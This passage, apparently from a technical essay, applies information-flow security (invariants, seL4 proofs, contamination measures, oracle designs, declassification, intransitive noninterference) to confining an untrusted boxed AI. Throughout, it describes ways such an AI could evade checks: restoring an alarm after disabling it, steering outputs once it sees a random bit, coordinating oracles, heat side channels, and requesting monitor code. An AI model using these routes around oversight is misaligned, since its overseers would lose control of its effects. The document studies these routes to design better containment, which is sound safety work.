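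Whoever writes the invariant has to decide what counts as good. For `add`, a range check would catch only some wrong sums, and an exact check would have to do the addition itself. Invariants are more useful where checking an answer is easier than computing it, as with prime factors. They can also miss errors that matter. Li and colleagues mention a file system that must not record a date such as June 32, but that check would not catch an AI that moved a deadline from June 12 to June 21.

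In 1987, Clark and Wilson designed a security model for businesses, based on invariants. The data that must remain valid are called constrained data items, and only programs called transformation procedures may change them. As Li and colleagues describe the model, certification rules require someone to establish that each procedure preserves the invariants. Enforcement rules then allow only the access specified in a certified list of triples, each naming a user, a procedure and a data item.

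A boxed AI could be a user in this model. Suppose it may request transfers between a company's accounts through a procedure that subtracts an amount from one account and adds it to another. The total stays the same whatever the AI requests. Clark and Wilson also require any procedure that takes unchecked outside data to handle every possible value, either by converting it to valid data or by rejecting it. The guarantee therefore holds for every possible AI, although the AI may still pay the wrong supplier if the triples allow it.

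Their model separates the duties of certifying a procedure and running it, so an AI that wrote a procedure should not also certify it. Li and colleagues say that a security officer usually certifies procedures by hand, which is slow and error-prone for large systems and impractical for code that arrives just before it runs.

### What invariants and noninterference each miss

*Unifying Facets of Information Integrity* (Birgisson, Russo and Sabelfeld, 2010) expresses several kinds of invariant as policies of one form. Each policy consists of an expression to evaluate before the program runs, another to evaluate afterwards, and a relation that must hold between the two results.

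| Policy | Before | After | Required relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* keeps its value | *x* | *x* | Equal |
| *x* stays positive if it starts positive | *x* > 0 | *x* > 0 | First implies second |
| *x* increases | *x* | *x* | First is less than second |
| *x* ends as 5 only if it started as 5 | *x* = 5 | *x* = 5 | Second implies first |

Program correctness also fits this form if its specification relates the data before a run to the data afterwards. Noninterference compares different runs, so it does not fit.

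Noninterference cannot naturally express the rule that a certain user may not write to a certain file. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a program that reads a file, appends a second copy of its contents and saves the result in the same file. All the data stays at one integrity level, so no forbidden flow occurs, but the file has changed. The program does violate the policy "the file keeps its value". An owner who wants to keep an AI from altering a log might therefore need this policy even if the log and everything the AI handles have the same label.

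Policies of this form concern only the start and end of a run. An AI could switch off an alarm, do something the alarm would have detected, and switch it back on, and the alarm's setting would count as unchanged. Birgisson and colleagues expect that extending the policies to intermediate states would be straightforward.

They also show that one monitor can enforce both invariants and noninterference. The monitor blocks assignments that would move untrusted information into trusted variables, and checks every invariant just before the program ends. If an invariant fails, the program cannot finish normally. They prove that the invariant check never stops a program that satisfies its invariants. The flow check, however, can stop a program that satisfies noninterference, such as one that copies an untrusted value into a trusted variable and then overwrites that variable with 0.

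Birgisson and colleagues ignore influence through termination because little information can pass that way in their setting. The valve example shows why that reasoning is unsafe for an AI box. If an AI can supply a value that breaks an invariant, the monitor will block the trusted program at its last step, so the AI can keep the program from finishing normally.

### The seL4 theorems

The microkernel seL4, the small core of an operating system, has a different guarantee, called integrity. Sewell, Winwood and colleagues (2011) proved two theorems about seL4 in *seL4 enforces integrity*. The integrity theorem sets an upper bound on write operations, limiting what a program can modify. Because programs can pass authority to one another, the authority confinement theorem limits how authority may change. Brecknell (2022), in *Explaining the seL4 integrity theorems*, describes the policy as a mandatory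 outer bound within which programs may grant access at their own discretion.

The machine-checked proof applies to the kernel's C code. Besides providing security, the theorem helps with proofs about programs that run on the kernel. For example, someone proving that a valve controller works can use it to rule out changes to the controller's memory by any program without the authority to make them. The theorem covers every program a box might contain, including an AI.

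But limiting where an AI can write is weaker than noninterference. If the policy lets the AI write to a shared buffer, the theorem does not restrict what it writes there. A valve controller that reads the buffer may then close the valve at the wrong time, even though the AI never wrote to the controller's memory. The theorem rules out direct tampering, which Biba compares to a knife attack, but not harm through data the controller reads, which Biba compares to poisoned food.

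The seL4 project proved information-flow security separately. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues verified it for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C, in what they believed was the first complete proof of this kind for a general-purpose microkernel. They proved a variant of intransitive noninterference, which can let information pass from one part of a system to another only through an approved intermediary. *Above and Beyond seL4 Noninterference and Binary Verification* (2013), a set of slides from NICTA, the Australian research center behind the proofs, attributes confidentiality to the information-flow theorem alone and isolation to the two theorems together.

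The seL4 project's names could mislead the owner of an AI box, because its developers use "integrity" to mean the limit on writing. To show that nothing the AI does influences a protected program, the owner would need the information-flow theorem, with the AI as the source, even though the slides associate that theorem with confidentiality.

Both theorems leave the policy to whoever configures the system. If the policy gives an AI authority over the valve, the kernel will enforce that policy correctly. Murray and colleagues also assume that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct, and they discuss covert channels that the proof does not cover.

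### A proof for every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (October 2026) avoids having to certify in advance every decision a set of rules might allow. Two parties agree on formal conditions that must hold throughout a task. The AI agent works in a sandbox and can act only through a gate, which runs a tool only if the agent supplies a proof that the call will preserve the conditions. The paper calls this gate the Airlock, but it is different from the Airlock designed by Abdollahi and colleagues.

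The running example is a contract between a family and a travel agency. The agency's agent may commit at most 2,000 euros including fees, may send the family's passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7. In one example session, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, then follows instructions in an email and tries to send the passport to a false address. The gate refuses both calls because the required proofs do not exist, so it does not need to detect the commission or recognize the email as an attack.

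The statement to prove resembles Li and colleagues' condition on *f*, but it has to allow for uncertainty. The agent may not see everything, and a tool may have several outcomes. Each tool therefore has a model that lists the states a call might produce, including states partway through. The agent must prove two things for every state that satisfies the conditions and is consistent with what it can see:

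1. The tool's model allows at least one result from that state.
2. Every result the model allows satisfies the conditions.

Without the first requirement, a call the model did not cover at all would pass vacuously, much as `add` did. The second requirement covers states partway through a call, so if the conditions required an alarm to stay on, an agent could not switch it off and then restore it.

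If the models cover everything the tools can do, the checker is sound and the gate runs as described, the conditions hold at every instant for every agent. This is compatible with the earlier result about every possible AI because *Proof-Carrying Contracts* allows the agent's requests to have effects. It requires noninterference only for everything else the agent does, which must not change the relevant part of the world, the contract's record of it or the internal state of a running tool. Each tool's input is also fixed when the call begins, so the agent cannot change a request after the check.

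An appendix states this isolation as two conditions on single steps. First, a step by the agent leaves the world, the record and the tool's internal state unchanged. Second, suppose two situations agree on those three things but may differ in what the agent is computing. Any change that the tool, the host computer or an outside service can make to the three things in one situation must also be possible in the other without any step by the agent. The proof then removes the agent's steps from a run one at a time, and the three things evolve as before. This is an unwinding argument of the kind van der Meyden and Zhang describe, and it lets engineers check the tools' models once for all agents.

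Another appendix considers an agent that can act without going through the gate. Suppose the agent has its own copy of the payment credentials and exceeds the budget while the gate is waiting. At least one assumption of the safety theorem must then be false:

- If the payment ledger does not change, it no longer describes the real account.
- If the ledger changes to show the overspending, either the model left out this possibility, or it included the possibility and the gate could not have shown that waiting was safe.
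- If the ledger describes the account correctly and still satisfies the conditions, the conditions do not protect the budget.

Extending the models to cover whatever an agent might do outside the gate would not solve this, because if overspending were possible during every call, the gate would have to refuse every call. A payment that bypassed the ledger would also leave it wrong, as before.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* assumes isolation and suggests using a container or lightweight virtual machine to provide it. The "world" in the theorem includes only what is relevant to the contract, such as charges and bookings, so it excludes heat from the processor unless someone adds it to the model. The payment provider must also respect its own spending limits, because no proof at the gate can prevent the provider from charging too much.

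The agent can still do nothing, and the theorem does not guarantee that the trip will be completed. But a contract can include a deadline, which handles one form of delay that was a problem in the valve program. A control routine that belongs to the gate starts to close the contract in time, whether or not the agent cooperates. In the travel example, the family then gets back the 300 euros it deposited for the agency.

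The hardest remaining task is writing the right conditions. If a travel contract requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, an agent could prove that every step is permitted while arranging a useless trip. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* proposes AI assistants that would look for such cases and explain them before the parties sign, but it reports no test of them. Some conditions also depend on judgment, such as the hotel ratings, which come from an AI model that both parties choose in advance. A hotel could write its description to get a high rating from that model, and the gate would accept the rating because the contract defines the model's output as the truth.

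## Measuring influence in bits

The gate in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* lets an agent affect the world within limits, which strict noninterference would not allow. An owner might want to measure that influence, for instance to compare an AI that picks one of four answers with an AI that writes reports. The standard measures from information theory, expressed in bits, capture how much somebody could learn about the AI's input, which is easy to confuse with the AI's power over events.

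### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a quantity is the average number of bits needed to describe its value. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy. A fair eight-sided die has 3 bits, since three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the face. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time has only 0.08 bits, because its result is rarely a surprise.

Write H(*X*) for the entropy of *X*, and H(*X* | *Y*) for the average entropy that *X* still has for someone who knows *Y*. The mutual information of *X* and *Y* is the difference:

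I(*X*; *Y*) = H(*X*) − H(*X* | *Y*).

If *X* is the face of the eight-sided die and *Y* is whether the face is even, knowing *Y* reduces the entropy of *X* from 3 bits to 2, so the mutual information is 1 bit. It is the same in both directions, since the face also settles the one-bit question of whether it is even. For an observer who already knows some third quantity *Z*, the formula becomes

I(*X*; *Y* | *Z*) = H(*X* | *Z*) − H(*X* | *Y*, *Z*).

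### Leakage and contamination

Mutual information gives exact formulas for leakage and for its dual, the contamination that Clarkson and Schneider define:

- Leakage = I(secret inputs; public outputs | public inputs)
- Contamination = I(untrusted inputs; trusted outputs | trusted inputs)

Leakage is what a spy learns about the secrets from the public outputs, given the public inputs. Contamination is what a trusted user learns about the attacker's inputs from the trusted outputs, given the trusted inputs.

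Their first example is a program with three one-bit variables:

`o := u xor t`

The operation `xor` gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The attacker supplies *u*, the user supplies *t* and reads *o* = *u* `xor` *t*, and both inputs are fair coin flips. A user who sent *t* = 1 and sees *o* = 1 can work out that *u* was 0, and the same reasoning gives *u* in the other cases. The user's uncertainty about *u* falls from 1 bit to 0, so the contamination is 1 bit.

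*Calculating Quantitative Integrity and Security for Imperative Programs* (Chothia, Novakovic and Singh) explains why the formula has to treat the trusted inputs as known. Suppose the attacker's input is a copy of the trusted input, and the program outputs the trusted input. The output then matches what the attacker sent, although the attacker had no effect on it. A user who already knows the trusted input learns nothing new from the output, so the formula correctly gives a contamination of zero.

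Contamination extends noninterference. If every value of *u* is possible for every value of *t*, the contamination is zero exactly when, for each *t*, the probabilities of *o* do not depend on *u*.

The total contamination from repeated runs can be less than the sum of the figures for each run. In another of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, the attacker fixes a string of bits *u*, and the user chooses which of those bits the program will show. Showing the last bit gives 1 bit of contamination, and showing the last two gives 2. A user who does both learns only 2 bits, not 3, because both runs show the last bit. Clarkson and Schneider therefore update the user's knowledge of *u* after each run before they measure the next. If an AI answers a fresh question each time, its answers don't need to overlap, and the total can equal the full sum.

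Although the two formulas are duals, the assumptions that go with them are not. A spy does not know the secrets in advance, so the public inputs that the spy chooses cannot depend on them. An attacker on integrity may well know the trusted inputs, since nobody has to keep them secret, and may craft an untrusted input to match, for example one that makes a particular sum overflow. Chothia and colleagues show that this matters for software. Existing tools calculate plain mutual information, and they give the right leakage if the analyst counts the public inputs among the outputs. The same trick overstates contamination by I(untrusted inputs; trusted inputs), so the analyst has to subtract that amount. (The theorem as printed has a plus sign there, but the derivation above it has the correct minus.)

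Chothia and colleagues also built a tool that calculates these integrity measures. It took a few hours on a desktop computer to analyze programs with about four million states (2^22). It can therefore handle a small filter or voting scheme, but a language model has far too many states.

### Suppression

Clarkson and Schneider also define suppression, the amount of information missing from an output, because contamination does not indicate whether the output is right. If a program is supposed to repeat a trusted input *t*, its suppression is H(*t* | *o*), the uncertainty about *t* that remains after seeing the output *o*. Three programs show that neither measure includes the other. In these calculations, *t*, the attacker's input *u* and the random noise *n* are each one fair coin flip.

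| Program | Contamination | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| `o := (t, u)` | 1 bit | 0 |
| `o := t xor n` | 0 | 1 bit |
| `o := t xor u` | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The pair (*t*, *u*) resembles an official bulletin to which an AI has added a comment. The original text is all there, but the comment counts as contamination even if every reader ignores it. With `t xor n`, noise destroys the message without an attacker. The one-bit output of `t xor u` can have a full bit each of contamination and suppression, because contamination measures what the attacker put in and suppression measures what went missing.

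Most programs should do more than repeat their input. For these, Clarkson and Schneider compare the actual output with the output of a correct program, the specification, and measure H(correct output | actual output). One specification adds up ten random bits. A faulty version that skips the first bit suppresses 1 bit of information. Another reads one element too many, from memory that the attacker may have filled with a random bit, and suppresses about 0.93 bits. The figure is slightly below 1 because a few totals reveal the correct sum. For example, a total of 0 is possible only if every bit was 0.

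Measuring suppression detects the sabotaged `add` method, which noninterference did not detect. The method always returns 0, so it suppresses all information about the correct sum.

It misses other kinds because, as Chothia and colleagues point out, it does not require the program to produce the correct result, only to preserve the information in it. A program that opens a valve whenever it should close it, and vice versa, suppresses nothing, because anyone can recover the correct position by reversing the actual one. Being able to recover the correct output helps when the output is a message, but it does not stop a wrongly set valve from flooding a building. And if the correct output never varies, as in Clarkson and Schneider's example of a specification that always returns 42, no version of the program can suppress anything. By the same reasoning, if the valve should always be closed, an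 AI that leaves it open has a suppression of zero.

Exchanging the labels does not turn suppression into a useful measure of secrecy. The dual of suppression would measure how much information about the correct public output is missing from the actual public output. Whether this amount is high or low, a program could reveal all its secrets or none of them. In the journal version of their paper, Clarkson and Schneider conclude that suppression has no "interesting" confidentiality dual.

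Leakage and suppression trade off when a program releases part of a secret, because they then add up to all the information in the secret. A person's date of birth contains about 8.5 bits if the year is already known. Publishing only the month leaks 3.6 bits and suppresses the other 4.9.

### An AI that cannot see the coin

Chothia and colleagues illustrate the measures with Libor, an interest rate calculated by averaging estimates from several London banks, some of which tried to rig it. They say that contamination measures how much control a dishonest bank has over the rate. That interpretation can be badly wrong for a box, though it is a natural one.

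Take `o := t xor u` again. A trusted program flips a fair coin to get *t*, the AI sends *u*, and *o* decides something the AI cares about. Suppose the AI has to send *u* without seeing *t*. Whichever bit it sends, *o* is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so the AI cannot make either result more likely. If the AI can see *t* first, it sends the same bit to get 0 and the opposite bit to get 1, and so it decides *o* every time. Contamination does not distinguish between these cases:

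| What the AI does | Can it choose *o*? | Contamination | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot see *t*, sends a random bit | No | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Cannot see *t*, always sends 1 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Sees *t*, picks a random value for *o* | Yes | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Sees *t*, always makes *o* equal 1 | Yes | 0 | 1 bit |

The last row is worrying because the AI has complete control, yet the contamination is zero, since anyone who knows *t* and the AI's habits already knows what it sent. Leaving *t* out of the formula does not fix this, because I(*u*; *o*) is zero in all four rows. Clarkson and Schneider avoid the problem by assuming, for simplicity, that the attacker cannot read trusted inputs, which the owner of a box has to ensure.

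Limiting inward flow can therefore limit what an AI brings about, even if the outward channel stays the same width. Suppose an AI hands over ten reports, one of them deliberately false, and the laboratory has time to check only one, chosen at random. The laboratory catches the false report one time in ten if the AI cannot predict the choice, but never if the AI learns the choice before it writes the reports. This is a stronger case for keeping an AI ignorant than the general worry about manipulation, because the benefit can be calculated.

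An AI that cannot steer *o* towards a bad result cannot steer it towards a good one either, so the trick suits decisions in which the AI should have no say, such as which reports to check. The AI must also commit to its choice before anything reveals the coin. Someone who sees both *t* and *o* can still work out *u*, so the AI can send that person a one-bit message. If the danger lies in what that person does next, the right figure for contamination is 1 bit.

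### Counting what could happen

Newsome, McCamant and Song, whose work Clarkson and Schneider discuss, measure an attacker's influence with a tool that estimates how many different outputs the attacker could cause. The base-2 logarithm of that number gives the influence in bits, so 2 possible outputs make 1 bit and 1,024 make 10. For confidentiality, McCamant and Ernst (2007), in *Quantitative Information Flow as Network Flow Capacity*, observe a program as it runs and calculate the maximum flow of information from its secret inputs to its public outputs.

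Clarkson and Schneider say that Newsome's influence measure equals their contamination for a single run if the program is deterministic and the attacker controls every input that isn't a fixed constant. The outputs must also be equally likely for the two to agree. Suppose a vault opens when it receives the right eight-bit code and otherwise stays shut. If the code it receives is random, the average contamination is about 0.04 bits, because the vault stays shut 255 times out of 256 and a shut vault reveals almost nothing about which wrong code somebody tried. The influence is 1 bit, because the vault can either open or stay shut. An AI that knows the code can open the vault every time, so the 0.04-bit average dangerously understates the risk.

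Counting is the better starting point for a box because it requires no assumptions about how the AI tends to behave. But it doesn't account for what the AI knows. In the coin example, fixing *t* leaves two possible values of *o*, so counting gives an influence of 1 bit whether or not the AI can see the coin.

### Why few bits can do great harm

Suppose an operator asks an AI 20 yes-or-no questions and acts on the answers. The answers can select among 2^20, or 1,048,576, courses of action. If one of these is a catastrophe and the AI knows which answers lead there, it can cause that catastrophe even if every other course is harmless. A single bit is enough if the question is whether to open a valve that would flood the building. Letting an AI choose among 1,048,576 empty storage slots for a file gives it 20 bits of influence but probably hurts nobody.

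The number of bits does limit something, namely how much worse than chance the AI can be. If it gives *b* yes-or-no answers and has no other way to act, then

P(disaster with the AI's answers) ≤ 2^*b* × P(disaster with random answers).

This holds because coin flips would produce any particular series of *b* answers once in 2^*b* tries, and the AI can at most produce the most harmful series every time. It also holds if the operator bases each question on earlier answers. If random answers would cause a disaster one time in a billion, 20 answers from a hostile AI raise the chance to at most about one in a thousand. With the valve, random answers cause a flood half the time, so one bit is enough to make a flood certain.

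The inequality is a reason to ration answers only if the owner also has evidence that random answers would be safe. That evidence is hard to get, because people would have to act on random answers as trustingly as on the AI's advice, and nobody can measure a one-in-a-billion risk by trial. The count must also include every choice the AI has. An AI that may stay silent has three options per yes-or-no question, and one that can delay its answers has more, as with the slow leaks through halting.

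### Low-bandwidth oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a design that relies on short answers from an oracle, an AI that can act only by answering questions. They assume that, in the worst case, at least one possible answer would lead to the oracle's release, the oracle is intelligent enough to find that answer, and release brings it the highest possible reward. An oracle that can say anything will therefore choose that answer.

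Their low-bandwidth oracle must pick from a list that leaves out every answer of this kind. At the extreme, the list contains only "yes" and "no". A longer list might include every message shorter than the shortest one that could do harm. A few bits can still be very useful. For example, an owner could ask which of several research projects is most likely to succeed, fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did than the random one.

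The design depends on the list being safe, so somebody has to establish that it is. The minimum length of a message that can persuade a person depends on facts about people, and Armstrong and O'Rourke offer no way to calculate it.

It also depends on the oracle optimizing only for the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are each safe but dangerous in combination. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe an owner who is confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but whose question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. The owner asks one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the rest. Each chooses from 32 safe messages, but together they can produce any of 1,024 combinations, and nobody has established that those combinations are safe. The plan works only if the owner can check and reward the first half, and shut that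 oracle down, before starting the next one.

In *Oracle paper*, a discussion of the proposal, one commenter imagines an oracle that answers every question with the same message until somebody reads it and the oracle gets its maximum reward. The reply is that an oracle interested only in the current episode has no reason to plan that far ahead. Another commenter worries that even such oracles might coordinate, because each could reason that similar oracles in similar situations give the same answer. The assumption about rewards does not obviously rule this out, since the oracles would not need to exchange messages.

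For a hostile AI that does not care about its reward, only the list offers any protection, and it was drawn up to prevent release, not every other harm. An answer to the question of which of 16 banks will fail next is only 4 bits long, but naming a sound bank could start a run that ruins it. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider such questions the worst to ask, because the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by predicting it. They recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. *Contest*, a forum post that offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, accepts that the answers are self-confirming but argues that allowing only a small number of them restricts the damage. This helps somewhat by limiting how many predictions the oracle can make come true, but the bank example shows that one can be enough to cause serious harm.

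Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design removes the incentive to manipulate and allows answers of any length. Their counterfactual oracle gets a reward only on the rare occasions when a machine hides its answer from everyone and later scores it against what happened. Otherwise the oracle gets no reward, and people read its answer after the oracle has shut down. It therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its prediction.

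An experiment tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a prediction changed the profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the network published a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. The experiment shows that the reward scheme teaches a simple program to ignore its own influence. It does not test whether a capable AI would accept the scheme. An AI with goals beyond its reward could also put anything into a long answer.

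### Flow around the interface

Counting an AI's answers makes sense only if the answers are its only way of affecting the world. In 2022, Andrew Critch defined two measures of the flow that goes around a chosen interface, and *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* builds on them. Critch had living things in mind, but the definitions apply equally well to a box. They divide the whole world into four parts: the interior *V*, here the AI's internal workings; its outputs *A*; its inputs *P*; and the environment *E*. With a prime for the state of each part a moment later, the measures are

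- infiltration = I(*V*′, *A*′; *E* | *V*, *A*, *P*)
- exfiltration = I(*P*′, *E*′; *V* | *A*, *P*, *E*)

combined over time, for example by taking the average or the maximum.

Exfiltration measures how much the AI's present internal state reveals about the next state of the outside world to an observer who already knows the outputs, the inputs and the environment. If the AI sends a manipulative letter through its output port, the exfiltration is zero, because the letter is part of *A*. Exfiltration is positive if the AI's heavy computation warms the valve controller in the same room. Zero exfiltration therefore means that all the AI's influence, however large, passes through the outputs, where a gate or a person can check it. Moon and Varshney's theorem assumes something similar.

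Infiltration is the corresponding measure for the inward direction. The coin trick fails if the AI can detect *t* through the power supply, even if the designers carefully keep *t* out of its inputs.

The same formula again has two readings, depending on what the interior is. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* treats the interior as a person and exfiltration as a privacy concern, because it would expose what goes on inside them. If the interior is an untrusted AI, exfiltration is influence that bypasses the gate.

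Both measures depend on the probability the analyst assigns to each history of the world, a weakness they share with contamination. Suppose that in every history the analyst considers, the AI overheats the room at noon. The analyst can then predict the heat from the clock alone, so the AI's internal state adds nothing to the prediction and the exfiltration is zero, even though the valve controller fails. To detect the danger, the analyst has to ask how warm the room would have been if the AI had acted differently, which is the comparison used in noninterference.

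## Letting answers out: declassification and endorsement

An owner who has confined an AI to one output port still has to let some answers through it. Strict noninterference forbids that, so the owner needs an exception, called declassification under the confidentiality reading and endorsement under the integrity reading.

Li and colleagues explain why programs need both declassification and endorsement. As a program runs, its results depend on more and more secrets, until hardly anyone may read them, and on more and more untrusted data, until nobody may rely on them. In the labeling system they describe, only code running with an owner's authority may relax that owner's label. In one example, a function takes a number anybody may have written, replaces it with 0 if it is negative, and endorses the result on behalf of Alice. An AI without Alice's authority cannot endorse its own answer, but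 if it supplies the function's input, it can get any number from 0 upwards endorsed.

### Releasing one bit and accepting one bit

A 32-bit secret number has about 4.3 billion possible values. If all are equally likely and the owner publishes only the parity (whether the number is odd or even), a spy learns exactly 1 bit, and about 2.1 billion values remain possible. Publishing the same parity a hundred times reveals nothing more. Publishing that one bit can still do harm, for instance if odd numbers belong to undercover agents, but the owner knows what the parity means and can decide whether to release it.

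Now suppose a boxed AI sends a 32-bit number to a trusted program, which opens a valve if the number is odd and closes it if the number is even. The program uses only one of the 32 bits, yet the AI still decides the valve's position by sending 1 or 0. If the program requests a hundred numbers, the AI makes that choice a hundred times. Withholding 31 bits protected the secret because the spy needed them, but the AI doesn't need the 31 ignored bits to control the valve.

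Declassifying the parity of a secret number tells a spy whether the number is odd or even, but not which odd or even number it is. Endorsing the parity of an AI's message lets the AI choose between odd and even. Since a single bit can be enough for a disaster, safety has to come from restricting which values can come out, not from limiting how much of the message the program uses. A program that used all 32 bits of a message to choose among four valve settings would be safe if engineers had established that all four settings were safe.

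Soloviev and colleagues find the same asymmetry in their logic. They can declassify along a formula, for example by permitting an agent to learn whether two secret bits are equal. If the bits are equal, the agent still may not learn whether both are 0 or both are 1. For integrity, they see no straightforward way to endorse influence along a formula, because influence and knowledge differ in structure.

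The parity example suggests why. Permission to learn a number's parity specifies exactly what the AI may learn, but permission to change a trusted number's parity doesn't specify the new value, because an AI could make 6 odd by turning it into 7 or into 4,000,001. Soloviev and colleagues instead endorse influence over a whole variable, if necessary only from a certain moment on. Their program `endorse(A, t); t := u` satisfies integrity, while `t := u; endorse(A, t)` does not. This permission doesn't limit the value of *t*, so the owner needs a separate condition, such as an invariant, to do that.

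### A checker that the AI cannot bypass

The usual way to impose such a condition is to put a checker between the AI and the world. The AI may affect the checker and the checker may affect the world, but the AI may not affect the world directly. Such a policy is intransitive because it permits those two flows without permitting the direct one.

Rushby's *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992) gives the example of a device that encrypts network traffic. The body of each message goes through an encryption unit, while the header, which network switches have to read, goes around it through a bypass. Information may get from the unencrypted side to the network only through these two parts. Goguen and Meseguer's purge test cannot express this policy. It would delete every action on the unencrypted side and require what reaches the network to stay the same,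 so no working device could pass.

Rushby credits Haigh and Young (1987) with the first satisfactory definition. Their purge deletes an action only if no chain of permitted flows leads from it, through later actions, to the observer. The table applies both purges to an AI that submits one patch before the checker acts and another afterwards, with the world as the observer.

| Action | Ordinary purge | Intransitive purge |
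|---|---|---|
| AI submits patch A | Deletes it | Keeps it |
| Checker acts | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| AI submits patch B | Deletes it | Deletes it |

The ordinary definition allows neither patch to affect the world. The intransitive definition allows patch A to affect it but not patch B, because the checker has not acted since the AI submitted patch B.

The proof method changes in only one place. In the standard unwinding argument, an action may change what an observer sees only in ways that depend on what that observer could already see. Rushby lets the change also depend on what the party performing the action could see, so a checker can pass on something the world had no access to. From this he derives a test that a designer can apply to a list of permissions. The policy holds if the AI cannot write to any storage location the world can read, and the same is true of every other pair between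 which the policy forbids direct flow. The test assumes that the machine enforces its permissions.

Intransitive policies are easy to get wrong. Goguen and Meseguer's first treatment of them was incorrect, and Rushby argues that Haigh and Young's unwinding theorem is probably either false or applicable to very few systems. Rushby used a computer to check the proof of his own version.

Van der Meyden argues in *A comparison of semantic models for intransitive noninterference* (2007) that even Haigh and Young's definition permits some flows that seem contrary to the policy. Suppose two AIs each have a separate checker. The definition lets the world depend on which AI acted first, although neither checker is allowed to know the order. The AIs might then cooperate to send a signal that neither checker could see. Van der Meyden's stricter definitions forbid this, because they let a party pass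 on only information that it is allowed to have itself.

An intransitive noninterference theorem proves that the AI cannot bypass the checker, but it does not restrict what the checker lets through, so a checker that approves everything the AI sends would satisfy the policy. Similarly, Rushby's encryption device would satisfy its policy even if the bypass sent whole messages out unencrypted. Rushby notes that specifying what the encryption unit and the bypass must do is "a separate problem".

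### When the AI steers what it learns

An attacker who cannot get around a checker may still influence when the system makes an exception. *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) describes a service that must keep new data secret until an embargo ends. The program releases the data if the request time is later than the embargo, but the requester supplies that time, so anyone can get the data early by sending a later time.

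Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, introduced a condition that rules this out. A system may release secrets, but an attacker must not be able to control whether or what it releases. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, state the condition by comparing four runs, one for each combination of two secrets and two attacker actions. If the public output is the same for both secrets under one action, it must be the same for both under the other. The embargo program fails because an early request time hides the new data and a late one reveals it. A program passes if it always publishes its secret, because the attacker can't influence the release.

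Each question an operator asks a boxed AI declassifies something, since it tells the AI what the operator wants and often includes facts. If the AI replies that it cannot continue without the monitoring system's code, and the operator sends the code, the AI has chosen what it learns. Robust declassification rules this out. The operator could decide before the first question which files the AI may see. Or a trusted program could compare each request with a list and endorse the request if it matches. Askarov and Myers would similarly let people choose their own request time if the service first checked that the time was in the past.

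Some versions of the condition skip any comparison in which a run never halts. Askarov and Myers object that a server, which is not meant to halt, then passes automatically even if it releases secrets improperly while running. Soloviev and colleagues describe a program that publishes its secret if the attacker sends 1 and otherwise loops forever. It also passes, though they say it arguably should not. A box that answers questions continuously needs one of the newer definitions by Askarov and Myers, which cover unfinished runs.

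### When the AI sends what it cannot read

Robust declassification makes confidentiality depend on integrity. Cecchetti and colleagues use a sealed-bid auction to show that integrity also depends on confidentiality. Alice sends her bid to an auctioneer whom both bidders trust. He endorses it, so that she cannot change it alone, and broadcasts it in a form that Bob cannot read. Bob adds 1 to the unreadable bid, which would be possible with homomorphic encryption, for example, and submits the result as his own. The auctioneer endorses Bob's bid and then reveals both. Bob always wins by the smallest possible margin, even though he did not know Alice's bid when he made his own.

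Robust declassification does not prevent this, because the auctioneer endorsed both bids before he released them. His mistake was to endorse a bid that Bob could not have read. Cecchetti and colleagues propose transparent endorsement, which lets a system endorse data only if whoever provided it could have read it. In their repaired auction, Alice's bid has a label that allows only her to release it. Anything Bob derives from her bid inherits that restriction, so the auctioneer cannot endorse it as Bob's.

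An operator who acts on an AI's answer in effect endorses it. Suppose the AI handles encrypted files and copies an encrypted approval code into its answer. A payment program decrypts the answer, finds a valid code and pays. Transparent endorsement rules this out because the AI never knew the code.

It also rules out a trick that Wittbold and Johnson described, in which a random bit fails to hide an insider's message. Here the AI can be the insider. A program picks a secret random bit *x*, shows it to the AI, receives a bit *y* in return and publishes *x* `xor` *y*. The random bit is meant to hide *y* from the public. But an AI that wants to publish a bit *z* can send *z* `xor` *x*, and the program then publishes *z*. As in the earlier coin example, the AI controls the output because it saw the random bit first.

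Transparent endorsement does not limit how much influence the AI has. Soloviev and colleagues note that `t := u`, which copies an untrusted value into a trusted variable, satisfies the condition. The program `if s = 1 then t := u` violates it, because the secret *s* determines whether the untrusted value is copied.

Nonmalleable information flow control combines robust declassification with transparent endorsement. The name comes from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is malleable if someone can turn one encrypted message into a related one. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* gives a reason to want both conditions. Even with robust declassification, an attacker who can influence a secret input may affect how much a later release reveals. For example, an AI that writes to a laboratory's secret log could influence what the laboratory reveals when it publishes part of the log.

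In the programming language that Cecchetti and colleagues designed, data that is both secret and untrusted must stay that way. The program cannot declassify it first, because declassification requires trusted data, and cannot endorse it first, because endorsement requires data the attacker could have read. A designer who cautiously labels an AI's answers "secret, untrusted", at the top of the flow order, could therefore never release them. The language also forbids declassification and endorsement in any part of a program that depends on untrusted data, so an AI cannot decide when its own answer becomes trusted.

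### An AI that proposes a patch

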